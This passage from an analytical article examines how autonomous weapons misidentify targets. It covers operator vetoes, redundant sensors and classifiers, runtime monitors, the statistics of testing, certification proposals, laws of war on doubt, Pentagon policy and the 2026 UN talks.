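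Evidence from Gaza is disputed. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, software that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If they are right, giving each operator more time might not have helped much, because the commanders had already decided to tolerate the errors.

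The made-up weapon from the first example shows how much the operator's information matters. It proposes 64 attacks, of which 45 are correct and 19 are wrong. Suppose an operator with a separate view of the target can recognise 80% of the wrong attacks but mistakenly stops 5% of the correct ones.

| Operator | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
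| None | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| Sees only the label and stops one attack in ten at random | 40.5 | 17.1 | 30% |
| Has a separate view and always uses it | 42.8 | 3.8 | 8% |
| Has a separate view but follows the machine half the time | 43.9 | 11.4 | 21% |

The critics are right about an operator who has only a few seconds and a symbol on a screen, because that person can do little except agree or refuse blindly. The case for a veto is much stronger when the operator has a separate source of information and time to consult it, as in most strikes on buildings. Even then, automation bias can remove more than half of the benefit. If a weapon has no contact with its operator after launch, nobody can veto the attack when it misidentifies a target.

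Teaching operators to distrust the machine would help only up to a point, because an operator who rejects correct labels as readily as wrong ones lets real missiles through. The Vincennes crew would have done better to check their beliefs against the ship's own data. Patriot's instructors later began teaching operators to query the system for the reason behind a label, which seems more useful than general suspicion, provided the crew have time to read the result.

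## Independent checks and what testing can prove

When no operator can check the target in time, designers can build a separate way of observing it into the weapon, so that the override layer has independent evidence.

| Added check | What enters | What it compares | On disagreement | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second sensor of another kind | For example, a radar reading of an object that a camera has picked out | The two sensors' evidence about one object | The weapon holds fire or moves for a better look | Time to aim the second sensor, and real targets that only one sensor can make out |
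| Second classifier, built differently | Usually the same picture | The two labels | The weapon holds fire | A little computing time, and real targets that either classifier misses |
| Runtime monitor | Direct measurements such as position and speed | The measurements and a fixed limit | A simple backup controller takes over | Little time, but lost attacks if the limit is too cautious |

### A second sensor

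On a cold day, a car's exhaust fumes can look solid to a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A camera image easily shows that they aren't, as Salay and Czarnecki point out in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022). A weapon could also check one sensor's reading against another's. If a camera-based classifier mistakes a combine harvester for a rocket launcher, a radar that measures the vehicle's shape might detect no launch tubes, and the weapon would hold fire.

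The weapon has to match the camera and radar readings to the same object. In a crowded street, it could pair the camera's picture of a bus with the radar echo of an army lorry behind it, and the check would then wrongly confirm the bus as a military target.

Adding another sensor, like using a sharper camera, mainly helps a weapon avoid mistakes about what kind of object it has detected. Radar and infrared can both confirm that a friendly jet is a jet without showing which side it belongs to.

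### A second classifier

The made-up weapon proposes 45 correct attacks and 19 wrong ones. In the next table, the weapon has a second classifier with the same error rates and can fire only when both classifiers label the object a target.

| Second classifier | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| Errors independent of the first one's | 40.5 | 0.4 | 1% |
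| Repeats half of the first one's false matches | 40.5 | 9.5 | 19% |
| Makes exactly the same errors | 45 | 19 | 30% |

If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the second classifier prevents nearly all the wrong attacks and causes the weapon to miss only four or five more targets. The benefit shrinks quickly as more of their errors overlap.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured the overlap in a driving simulator. They recorded 2,000 pictures from a virtual car and ran five detectors of different designs on them. A detector made an error if it missed an object, mislabelled it or reported one that wasn't there. One detector alone was wrong about 19% of objects on average, while all five were wrong about the same 4.4%. No voting scheme can correct those. (The 4.4% isn't a rate of wrong attacks, because it includes objects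 that every detector missed.)

Combining detectors of different designs helped more than giving one detector extra cameras. Two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong about the same 16% of objects, while the best pair of different designs shared errors on only 7%. Another mixed pair, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, shared errors on 9.6%, although independent errors would have overlapped on about 3.4% at most. One detector with five cameras, spaced up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre, got 9.7% of objects wrong in all five views.

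Requiring all five detectors to agree lowered mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 52 for the single detector to 41, because the rule rejected many correct detections. A majority vote scored 56. A weapon designer might still prefer unanimity, since missing a truck is often better than bombing a bus, but the lower score gives some idea of how many real targets such a weapon could miss.

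Another approach compares the models before they reach a label. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measure the angle between the internal features of an object detector and those of a separate general-purpose vision model, and flag the picture as unsafe when the angle is wide. They built this method to catch missed pedestrians and workers, so someone would have to test whether it also catches civilians labelled as targets.

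### How often models share mistakes

The most striking evidence of overlap comes from ordinary photographs. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared 13 networks that differed in design, starting values, order of training data and other settings. Each network correctly classified about 69% of the 50,000 pictures set aside for checking models in ImageNet, a standard collection.

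| Result for a picture | Expected from independent errors | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 13 networks right | 0.8% | 48.2% |
| All 13 networks wrong | Almost never | 14.3% |
| Networks split | 99.2% | 37.5% |

The middle column is calculated as if every picture were equally hard. If the networks' errors were independent, all 13 would be wrong on about one picture in four million, but they were all wrong on about one in seven. Mistakes in ImageNet's labels explain only a small part of the difference. Another 11 networks, chosen to be as different as possible, had a similar pattern.

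Meding and colleagues then removed the pictures that nearly all the networks got right or nearly all got wrong. On the rest, many pairs of networks agreed barely more often than chance would predict. A vote can therefore correct many errors on pictures of medium difficulty, but it doesn't help with the hardest ones. People could tell which of two pictures the networks would get wrong 81% of the time. This is a modest argument for showing operators the picture as well as the result of the vote.

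These networks are old, and most were trained on the same images, so the figures don't carry over directly to a modern weapon. But the problem seems to persist in better models. Kim and colleagues found two language models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose that answer.

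Voting often helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, cites an experiment in which a vote among three programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models gave less than half the gain expected if the models were independent. It recommends measuring independence, and measuring it again whenever a model changes. It also warns that using different models can't correct a mistake in the specification they all follow. For a weapon, the training labels are part of that specification, so ten models trained on the same mistaken labels could all agree and be wrong.

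### Runtime monitors and the Simplex architecture

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn of nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Then an automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this as an example of a runtime monitor, which checks a system while it runs and intervenes before it breaks a limit.

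The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, devised by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, though nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A much simpler, safe controller serves as a backup, and a monitor determines when to switch between the two.

Engineers write the limit as a measurable condition. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, the distance between them minus 30 must never fall below zero. The monitor also has to act early enough for the backup to work. A drone flying at speed *v* that can slow down at a rate *a* needs a distance of

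*v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, slowing by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres. A monitor that enforces the edge of a permitted area must therefore switch to the backup at least 40 metres before the edge, plus a margin for navigation error.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can update the main controller without verifying the monitor again. They also ask, "who checks the checker?" Advocates of Simplex answer this by keeping the switching logic and the backup simple enough to verify thoroughly.

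A cautious monitor can make a system less effective even when the main software is working well. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) say in *Synergistic Simplex* that their earlier monitor for self-driving cars could substantially reduce performance, because its only response was a full stop. In the new version, the monitor reports which limit a plan would break, and the driving software can propose another plan. If that plan also fails the check, the backup takes over. The ethical governor's reports to its planning software served much the same purpose as the monitor's.

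### Why a monitor cannot check for combatants

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier monitor, which deals with a perception error and so might seem to be a model for weapons. A neural network looks for obstacles in the road while a simple geometric program groups lidar points into solid objects. Under stated conditions, the program is guaranteed to find any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If it finds one that the network missed and the car might hit, the car stops.

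This works because the car doesn't need to know what the obstacle is. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that knowing which parts of the road are occupied is enough to avoid a collision. A weapon that misidentifies a bus has usually detected the bus but given it the wrong label, and *Synergistic Simplex* states that the earlier monitor does not cover classification. The weapon couldn't copy the car's caution either, because if it held fire whenever it detected a solid object, it would never attack anything on the ground.

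A monitor that checks whether a person is a combatant would need a simple test that people trust more than the trained model. No such test exists, and if one did, the weapon could use it instead of the model.

Bansal and colleagues also note that safety standards prohibit the safety layer from using unverifiable output from machine learning. They argue for exceptions under strict conditions, such as using lane markings found by a network whose errors are separate from the obstacle detector's. A label-only rule in a weapon fails that condition because it relies on the same output it is supposed to check.

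Direct measurements can still expose some wrong labels. A monitor could reject "ballistic missile" for a track that is too slow to be one, or "tank" for a vehicle three metres long. A label that passes such a check may still be wrong. These checks would not have helped the Tornado if its descent was within the range of descents measured for real anti-radiation missiles, and they cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer by speed or size.

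Monitors are therefore best suited to enforcing limits on position, time, speed and the number of shots. They can stop a weapon from leaving its assigned area or firing again after its first attack, even when the classifier is badly wrong.

### A two-stage design from civilian driving

Salay and Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo, sketched a check on classification in self-driving cars but presented no working system or test results.

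1. Software removes the effects of lighting, position and viewing angle from the picture as far as it can.
2. A fast neural network gives each class a share and reports its confidence.
3. If the confidence is high enough, or there is no time to continue, the system uses this result.
4. Otherwise, a slower program uses written knowledge about the classes to list other possible answers. It then chooses yes-or-no questions about the picture that would help decide between them.
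5. Neural networks answer these questions. If one of their answers is too uncertain, the slower program can investigate that question in the same way.

For example, flowers tied to a bicycle might confuse the fast network. The slower program could identify the odd shapes as flowers and conclude, from its stored information about bicycles, that they make no difference.

If there is no time for this, the car can act on a set of classes instead of one. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a person walking beside a bicycle. The network gives "cyclist" 0.55, "pedestrian" 0.40 and "car" 0.05. The first two total 0.95, so if the shares are well calibrated, there is a 95% chance that one of those two classes is right. The car then takes an action that is safe for both, such as slowing down.

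Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that a safe action may not exist. A drone that assigns a probability of 0.55 to "soldier" and 0.40 to "farmer" can hold fire, and at worst a target escapes. But a warship that assigns the same probabilities to "missile" and "airliner" has no safe choice, because firing may kill the passengers and waiting may lose the ship.

The design also depends on the fast network giving low confidence scores when it is wrong. The mourners scored 0.97 as combatants, so the slower stage would not have started. A weapon designer could fix this by running that stage before every attack when there is time. A question such as "are they carrying a coffin?" might then have saved the mourners, if someone had included funerals in the program's stored knowledge.

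Even so, the slower program queries networks that receive the same image, so a defect in the image can affect all their answers. Salay and Czarnecki argue that appearance alone can't define a cyclist, because the definition depends on a person riding and powering the machine. Those facts are usually visible, but membership of an armed group often isn't, so the program could make many sensible queries and still be unable to determine whether someone is a member.

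### How many clean tests are enough?

None of these checks is certain to catch a wrong label, so buyers need to know how often the whole weapon fails. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that neither testing nor verification can guarantee that such a system will behave only as its designers anticipated. There is also a statistical limit on what testing can prove, even when every test goes well.

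If a weapon wrongly attacks a protected object with probability *p*, the chance that it makes no such mistake in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run this long would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives, for large *n*,

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, they need about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 in total if the weapon fails once.

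Patriot units shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties in Iraq. To show in advance that the rate would be lower, testers would have had to fly about 61,500 sorties past Patriot batteries without a shootdown. Hobbs and colleagues cite a far stricter limit for commercial aviation of one catastrophic-type failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the same method would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers therefore have to rely heavily on analysing the design, which is practical for a short rule about position but not yet for a large neural network.

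The override rules are harder to test than the weapon as a whole, because they matter only when the classifier is wrong. If the classifier mislabels 1 in 1,000 protected objects, 300,000 trials will produce about 300 errors. If the rules block all 300, the testers have shown only that the rules let through fewer than about 1% of such errors. Testers can collect difficult cases to get more errors, but those errors may differ from the ones that occur in war.

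The trials must also be independent. A drone camera that films one ambulance for three minutes may produce 5,000 pictures, but they are closer to one trial than to 5,000. And the trials must represent the conditions of use. More trials in familiar scenes would not have shown how badly the radar models performed in new ones.

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, says that tests should represent the variety and complexity of the planned environment "to the greatest extent practicable". This is sensible, but the 3/*n* calculation does not account for conditions that were impractical to include. Simulation can supply many more trials, though the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches a real battlefield.

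### Enemies and software updates

The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to make the weapon fail. Suppose a classifier labels ambulances correctly except when they have a certain pattern on the roof, and none of the 300,000 test vehicles had that pattern. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on ambulances, and the real failure rate may rise from almost zero to almost 100%.

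If the enemy planted the weakness by tampering with the training data, tests would reveal it only if they happened to include the objects that trigger it. It is well worth hiring people to attack the model, but one team's attacks are not a random sample of those a foreign intelligence service might try, so their failure does not show that the service would fail too.

After an update, a classifier may make new mistakes on objects it used to label correctly, so the old version's successful trials are only indirect evidence about the new one. An army that updated its model every month and wanted fresh proof of a 1 in 100,000 failure rate each time would need about 10,000 trials a day. It could instead test each version on the same recorded data, but developers would gradually tune the model to those recordings, and the results would overstate the weapon's performance elsewhere.

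If the army never updates the software, it keeps known faults and falls behind changes in the enemy's equipment. A separate position monitor makes updates more practical because the test evidence for the monitor stays valid when the classifier is updated, as long as the update doesn't change the monitor or its inputs.

### Proposals for certification

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed "meaningful human certification" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She considers it a better goal than "meaningful human control" because people under time pressure make many mistakes. In 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

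Cummings wants certification at two levels. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the military would have to prove that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than people could in similar circumstances. She also wants to end American weapon makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

She thinks the Tomahawk missile already meets the second standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. When a weapon does, much depends on the first standard, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

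Proving that a weapon makes fewer errors than people could be much easier than proving an error rate of 1 in 100,000. If human crews misidentified 1 protected object in 1,000, about 3,000 trials without an error would be enough. But testers would need to measure the human rate under the same conditions, and a weapon with a similar average error rate could still have a fault that every copy repeats. Cummings herself raises the most serious objection, which is that engineers do not know how to test these systems for all their possible errors or predict when a vision model will misidentify something. There is therefore not yet a reliable way to establish that a weapon meets the standard she proposes.

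Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The developer would have to demonstrate robustness, human oversight, verification, explainability and privacy. It would also have to supply a "model card" listing the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, the system's known failures, and the uses it was not certified for.

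The list of unsuitable uses seems especially valuable. A card stating that Maven was trained on images of Afghanistan would have warned staff before they tried it in Ukraine. But a card cannot list failures that nobody has found, and a commander in a hurry might ignore it, as officials reportedly ignored the warnings about old target files before Minab.

The group also proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It cites research suggesting that people can't form a basic understanding of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that extra time helps less after about seven. Commanders could waive the rule and notify Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

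Five seconds would give an operator some chance to notice an obvious mistake, but it would not have made up for the Tornado's missing IFF reply or the battery's missing communications equipment. The figure fits poorly with Americans for Responsible Innovation's own account of Patriot, in which an operator with ten seconds or less could not process and override a recommendation. The exemption could also cover most air defence systems, the kind involved in the best-documented misidentifications. The group accepts that time is not enough without training and a display that explains the machine's recommendation.

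Certification would also slow purchases at a time when the Pentagon's leaders want to adopt AI at "wartime speed". The group replies that requirements are harder to impose once a weapon is in service and units depend on it. This is a good argument for checking early, but a card written before the contract describes only the first version of the software. To remain useful, certification would have to cover every update that changes what the classifier labels a target.

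## How much misidentification law and policy allow

Anyone who certifies a weapon needs to know how many mistakes are acceptable, but neither the laws of war nor US policy sets a maximum false-positive rate. The law does have a rule about doubt, in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### The rule on doubt

Under Article 50(1) of the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for things that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that they are not in military use.

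Article 57 also requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. Relying on an old target file is hard to justify under this rule, because planners can often check a building against newer imagery.

These rules do not protect friendly forces, because the protocol defines an attack as violence "against the adversary". The rule on doubt therefore did not apply to the Tornado, and armies have to prevent friendly fire through their own orders. A separate rule, Article 41, protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as having surrendered or being too badly hurt to fight.

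The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of posts on the US military's legal manual, gives the number of states that have ratified the protocol as 177 in one post and 174 in another. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. Customary law binds every state, with or without a treaty, but states disagree about whether it includes the presumption of civilian status.

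The US position has moved closer to the protocol. The 2016 edition of the manual stated that customary law contained no such presumption, according to a third post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series. Under the July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and civilian-type objects are protected unless the available information, evaluated in good faith, indicates otherwise. According to a footnote, this should not be read as a courtroom rule of evidence. The revision also added a section on verifying targets. When announcing the revision, the U.S. Department of Defense stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

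### Why "in case of doubt" is not a number

The protocol doesn't state how much doubt is enough to trigger the rule, so a designer can't derive a confidence threshold from it, such as counting any score below 0.95 as doubt. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, notes that no authority or scholar claims that any doubt at all rules out an attack. A post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series criticizes the new wording in the American manual for the same gap. Doubt almost always exists in targeting, so a legal adviser who tells a commander to presume civilian status "in case of doubt" should be able to explain how much certainty would overcome the presumption, but the manual gives no figure.

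Any single figure would also be wrong somewhere. Suppose a commander wants to minimise expected harm. A wrong attack does harm *h*, and letting a real target go does harm *m*. Firing is better only if the probability that the target is real exceeds

*h* / (*h* + *m*)

If killing a farmer is 99 times as bad as letting one army lorry escape, the probability threshold for firing is 0.99. If a ship's captain thinks shooting down an airliner would be as bad as losing the ship, the threshold is 0.5. The protocol doesn't require this calculation, and a presumption in favour of civilians seems to rule out firing at a probability of 0.5. But the examples show why a threshold that suits a drone over farmland could be disastrous on a warship, and vice versa.

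The duty to verify in Article 57 causes another difficulty, because what is feasible depends on the situation. The duty can therefore require different behaviour from two drones with the same score. A drone with a score of 0.96 that could circle once more for a better picture probably ought to do so. Another drone with that score, watching a gunner about to fire on a crowd, may have no time.

The ICRC goes further and argues that no numerical value in a target profile could represent these judgements. In its example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for his own gain remains protected, but if he steals them to help the enemy, he may be a lawful target during the theft. A camera would record the same actions in both cases. Even agreed signals can be ambiguous. Canada and the United States treat a white flag as a request to negotiate, whereas France and Belgium treat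 it as surrender.

The ICRC also argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, since nobody makes a decision after that. The user would then have to judge in advance that every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and time it is active, would be lawful. States disagree about when an attack begins, but if the ICRC is right, setting a threshold means deciding how much doubt is acceptable about people nobody has seen yet.

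### Correct labels that are correct by luck

A high score can also be right for bad reasons. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies a traditional philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief. It describes a soldier who decides that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is treating him. The man is a civilian, but MSF also treats wounded fighters, so the soldier's belief is true but not justified.

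In another of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank is aiming at a military building when her data feed warns that civilians are walking past it. The feed has been reliable, so she is justified in believing the warning. In fact the enemy has taken over the feed and invented the civilians, but by coincidence real civilians are walking past. Her belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers would say she doesn't know that civilians are there. They call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who published the first examples in 1963.

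Devitt considers a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which a person passes only if their belief would have changed had the facts been different. If the street had been empty, the soldier would still have believed the false feed, so she fails the test.

Testers can do something similar with a classifier. If it correctly labels a rocket launcher standing on sand, they could put a bus on the same sand and see whether the label changes. The radar network that recognised vehicles from the ground around them would do badly on such a test, despite its good scores on ordinary pictures. A count of correct labels includes those that were right by luck, and the same classifier may be wrong in the next place the weapon goes. An override layer can't tell which labels were lucky either.

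Devitt's approach suggests one useful rule. She imagines a drone that normally identifies targets using its own vision, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, its vision alone may not be enough, and it may have to withdraw. A rule could require withdrawal when too few of these sources are available, regardless of how the weapon has labelled the target. It would have applied to the Patriot battery whose communications equipment was still in transit. But an enemy who learned of the rule could stop the weapon from firing by jamming its radio, so the rule suits drones that can fly home better than batteries defending a base.

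The law requires a good-faith assessment of the information a person had, not knowledge in this strict sense, so an officer deceived by a false feed has not necessarily broken it. Devitt's chapter is also conceptual and includes no weapon tests.

### Comparing weapons with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, who led the design of the ethical governor, prefers to judge machines against human soldiers. He doesn't expect machines to be perfect, but he thinks using them would save lives if they misidentified fewer civilians than soldiers do. This standard is attractive because soldiers make many such mistakes. Devitt adds the case of a missile that detects a child walking into the target building and aborts the strike, which the person who fired it could no longer do.

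But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths, because the number of wrong attacks in the earlier formula also depends on how many protected people the weapon encounters. In an invented example, soldiers wrongly attack 10 of every 1,000 civilians they encounter, and machines wrongly attack 5. If the army uses machines in three times as many encounters because they are cheap and risk no crew, it will wrongly attack 15 civilians instead of 10. Arkin's comparison works only if the army would otherwise have sent soldiers on the same missions.

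In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study for the research organisation CNA, Lewis (2018) reviewed common fears about military AI, including that it would be poor at telling fighters from civilians. He concluded that the real risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from these problems was low. He thought critics either misjudged the technology or overlooked the larger process in which armies use weapons. He also saw opportunities for AI to make war less harmful.

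Lewis did not think military AI was safe by default. He argued that the public debate neglected dangers in areas such as testing, training and institutional preparation. He compared it to BP's safety rules, which required staff to put lids on their coffee cups while walking, three years before the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. He also warned that AI could make targeting more opaque, as in "signature strikes", in which forces attack people whose behaviour fits a pattern without knowing who they are.

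The study's reassurance rests on an argument about how militaries work, not on measured error rates for machines and soldiers. The process Lewis relied on has also changed. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the reaction may lead to a partial restoration of the programme. This doesn't prove that the cuts caused the deaths, since the period includes a war with Iran, but Lewis's conclusion needs checking again now that fewer people do this work.

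Critics of the comparison with soldiers say that the data for it do not exist, and they seem to be right about that. The error rate for soldiers may even be getting harder to find. Turse reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database, and *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

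Some objections would remain even with better data. Paul Scharre worries that all copies of a weapon may make the same mistake at once, a risk that a low average error rate can hide. Other critics think it is wrong to let a machine select a person to kill, however rarely it errs. Devitt mentions one version of this objection, that such a death lacks dignity, but leaves it aside. The ICRC argues that the protocol's legal duties fall on human beings, who must judge each attack in context and answer for it. These objections are strongest against weapons that target people and weak against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, unless the gun misidentifies a target.

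### Maven in Somalia

Some evidence on AI and civilian harm comes from the Pentagon's Maven software, which does not itself fire weapons. Shabibi (2026) examines its early use in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept. The US military introduced Maven at Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose with the arrival of AI and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

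The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted, so the analysis cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. It relies instead on when the software arrived, but other things changed around the same time. In March 2017, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the air campaign grew. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

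Comparing total civilian deaths before and after the software is introduced can mislead. If, for example, 20 strikes killed 10 civilians before and 50 strikes killed 20 afterwards, deaths would have doubled, but deaths per strike would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. Even the per-strike comparison would be unreliable if commanders had started attacking more doubtful targets. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need records of individual strikes, with and without Maven, against similar targets under the same rules.

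The Somalia analysis therefore doesn't establish that Maven caused the harm. But it weakens the claim that AI has already made American strikes safer, because Somalia was an early chance for that benefit to appear.

Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and badly wounded a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the mistake was about the status of the people inside, so a test of vehicle detection would count this case as a success.

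### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These are mainly uses of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. The definition covers a jet that software mistakes for a missile, but it fits less well when people choose the wrong target themselves. If the reports about Minab are correct, planners intended to hit that building because their file labelled it as military.

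The current text, from January 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Choosing the area, the target type and the moment of launch could be enough, if officials consider that appropriate for the weapon.

Several of the directive's other requirements are relevant to override layers. Tests must be realistic and include enemies who adapt. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. After a software change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive gives no maximum error rate for any of these requirements.

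The U.S. Defense Department's directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But it exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The exemption makes sense where systems must act quickly in combat, but it is harder to justify for a review that takes place years earlier.

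In 2026, as the Pentagon pushed to put more AI into weapons, people disagreed about the directive's definitions and what "autonomous weapons" meant. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions needed an update. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since settled on changes. Because the directive is a department policy and not a statute, the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

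### Limits on targets, places and time

The ICRC wants a treaty that works mainly by limiting where and against what people use autonomous weapons. ICRC (2026) proposes that the treaty ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly. For all others, it would limit target types, duration, scale, area and situations of use, and require human supervision and a way to switch them off.

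An earlier report, which the ICRC published with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in June 2020, mainly proposes controls to combine rather than bans. These include limits on the weapon itself, such as its targets or operating time, limits on its surroundings, such as barriers to keep civilians out, and measures for human supervision. *Operationalising human control*, an article on Grounded Curiosity, an Australian site for military professionals, stresses that human input at earlier stages can't replace control during use, and that some weapons may have to work at human speed.

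| Limit | Mistakes it would prevent | Mistakes it would leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No weapons that target people | Mourners labelled as soldiers, or an attack on a man who has just surrendered | A bus labelled as a rocket launcher, with people inside |
| Only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships | An ordinary house wrongly judged to be in military use | A jet labelled as a missile, or a friendly radar taken for an enemy one |
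| A small area | Wrong labels outside it | Wrong labels inside it |
| A short operating time | Attacks on people who arrive after the operators last checked | Mistakes about objects present from the start |
| No civilians in the area | Most attacks on civilians | Attacks on friendly forces, or on civilians who enter unnoticed |
| A cap on the number of strikes | Repeats of the same mistake | The first wrong attack |
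| Supervision and a way to switch off | Mistakes an operator can recognise in time | Mistakes that look correct on the screen |

Limits on target types reduce the ways a weapon can misidentify a target if designers also remove the forbidden classes from its target profiles. A weapon that searches only for radar emissions cannot label the mourners as combatants, and it is unlikely to misidentify them as a radar. If the forbidden classes stay in the profiles, the limits may have the same weakness as any rule that relies on a label.

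A radar or a missile is a military object wherever it is, so its legal status is unlikely to change between activation and attack, whereas a house becomes a lawful target only in particular circumstances. The ICRC says existing autonomous weapons mostly attack objects that are always military, usually away from civilians and under supervision. Its proposals would largely turn this practice into law, except for landmines, which armies have used much less carefully. The ICRC worries about a trend towards new weapons that attack more varied targets in more varied places.

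The ban on unpredictable weapons could have a much wider effect. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to "blind firing". Read strictly, the ban might prohibit nearly every weapon with a trained image classifier, and so most new designs, because engineers cannot fully explain why such a model assigns the labels it does. But if a measured error rate in known conditions counts as prediction, the ban might cover only a few experimental swarms.

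### The UN decision of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they instructed a group of government experts to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states postponed deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

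Most participating governments considered existing law inadequate for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms.

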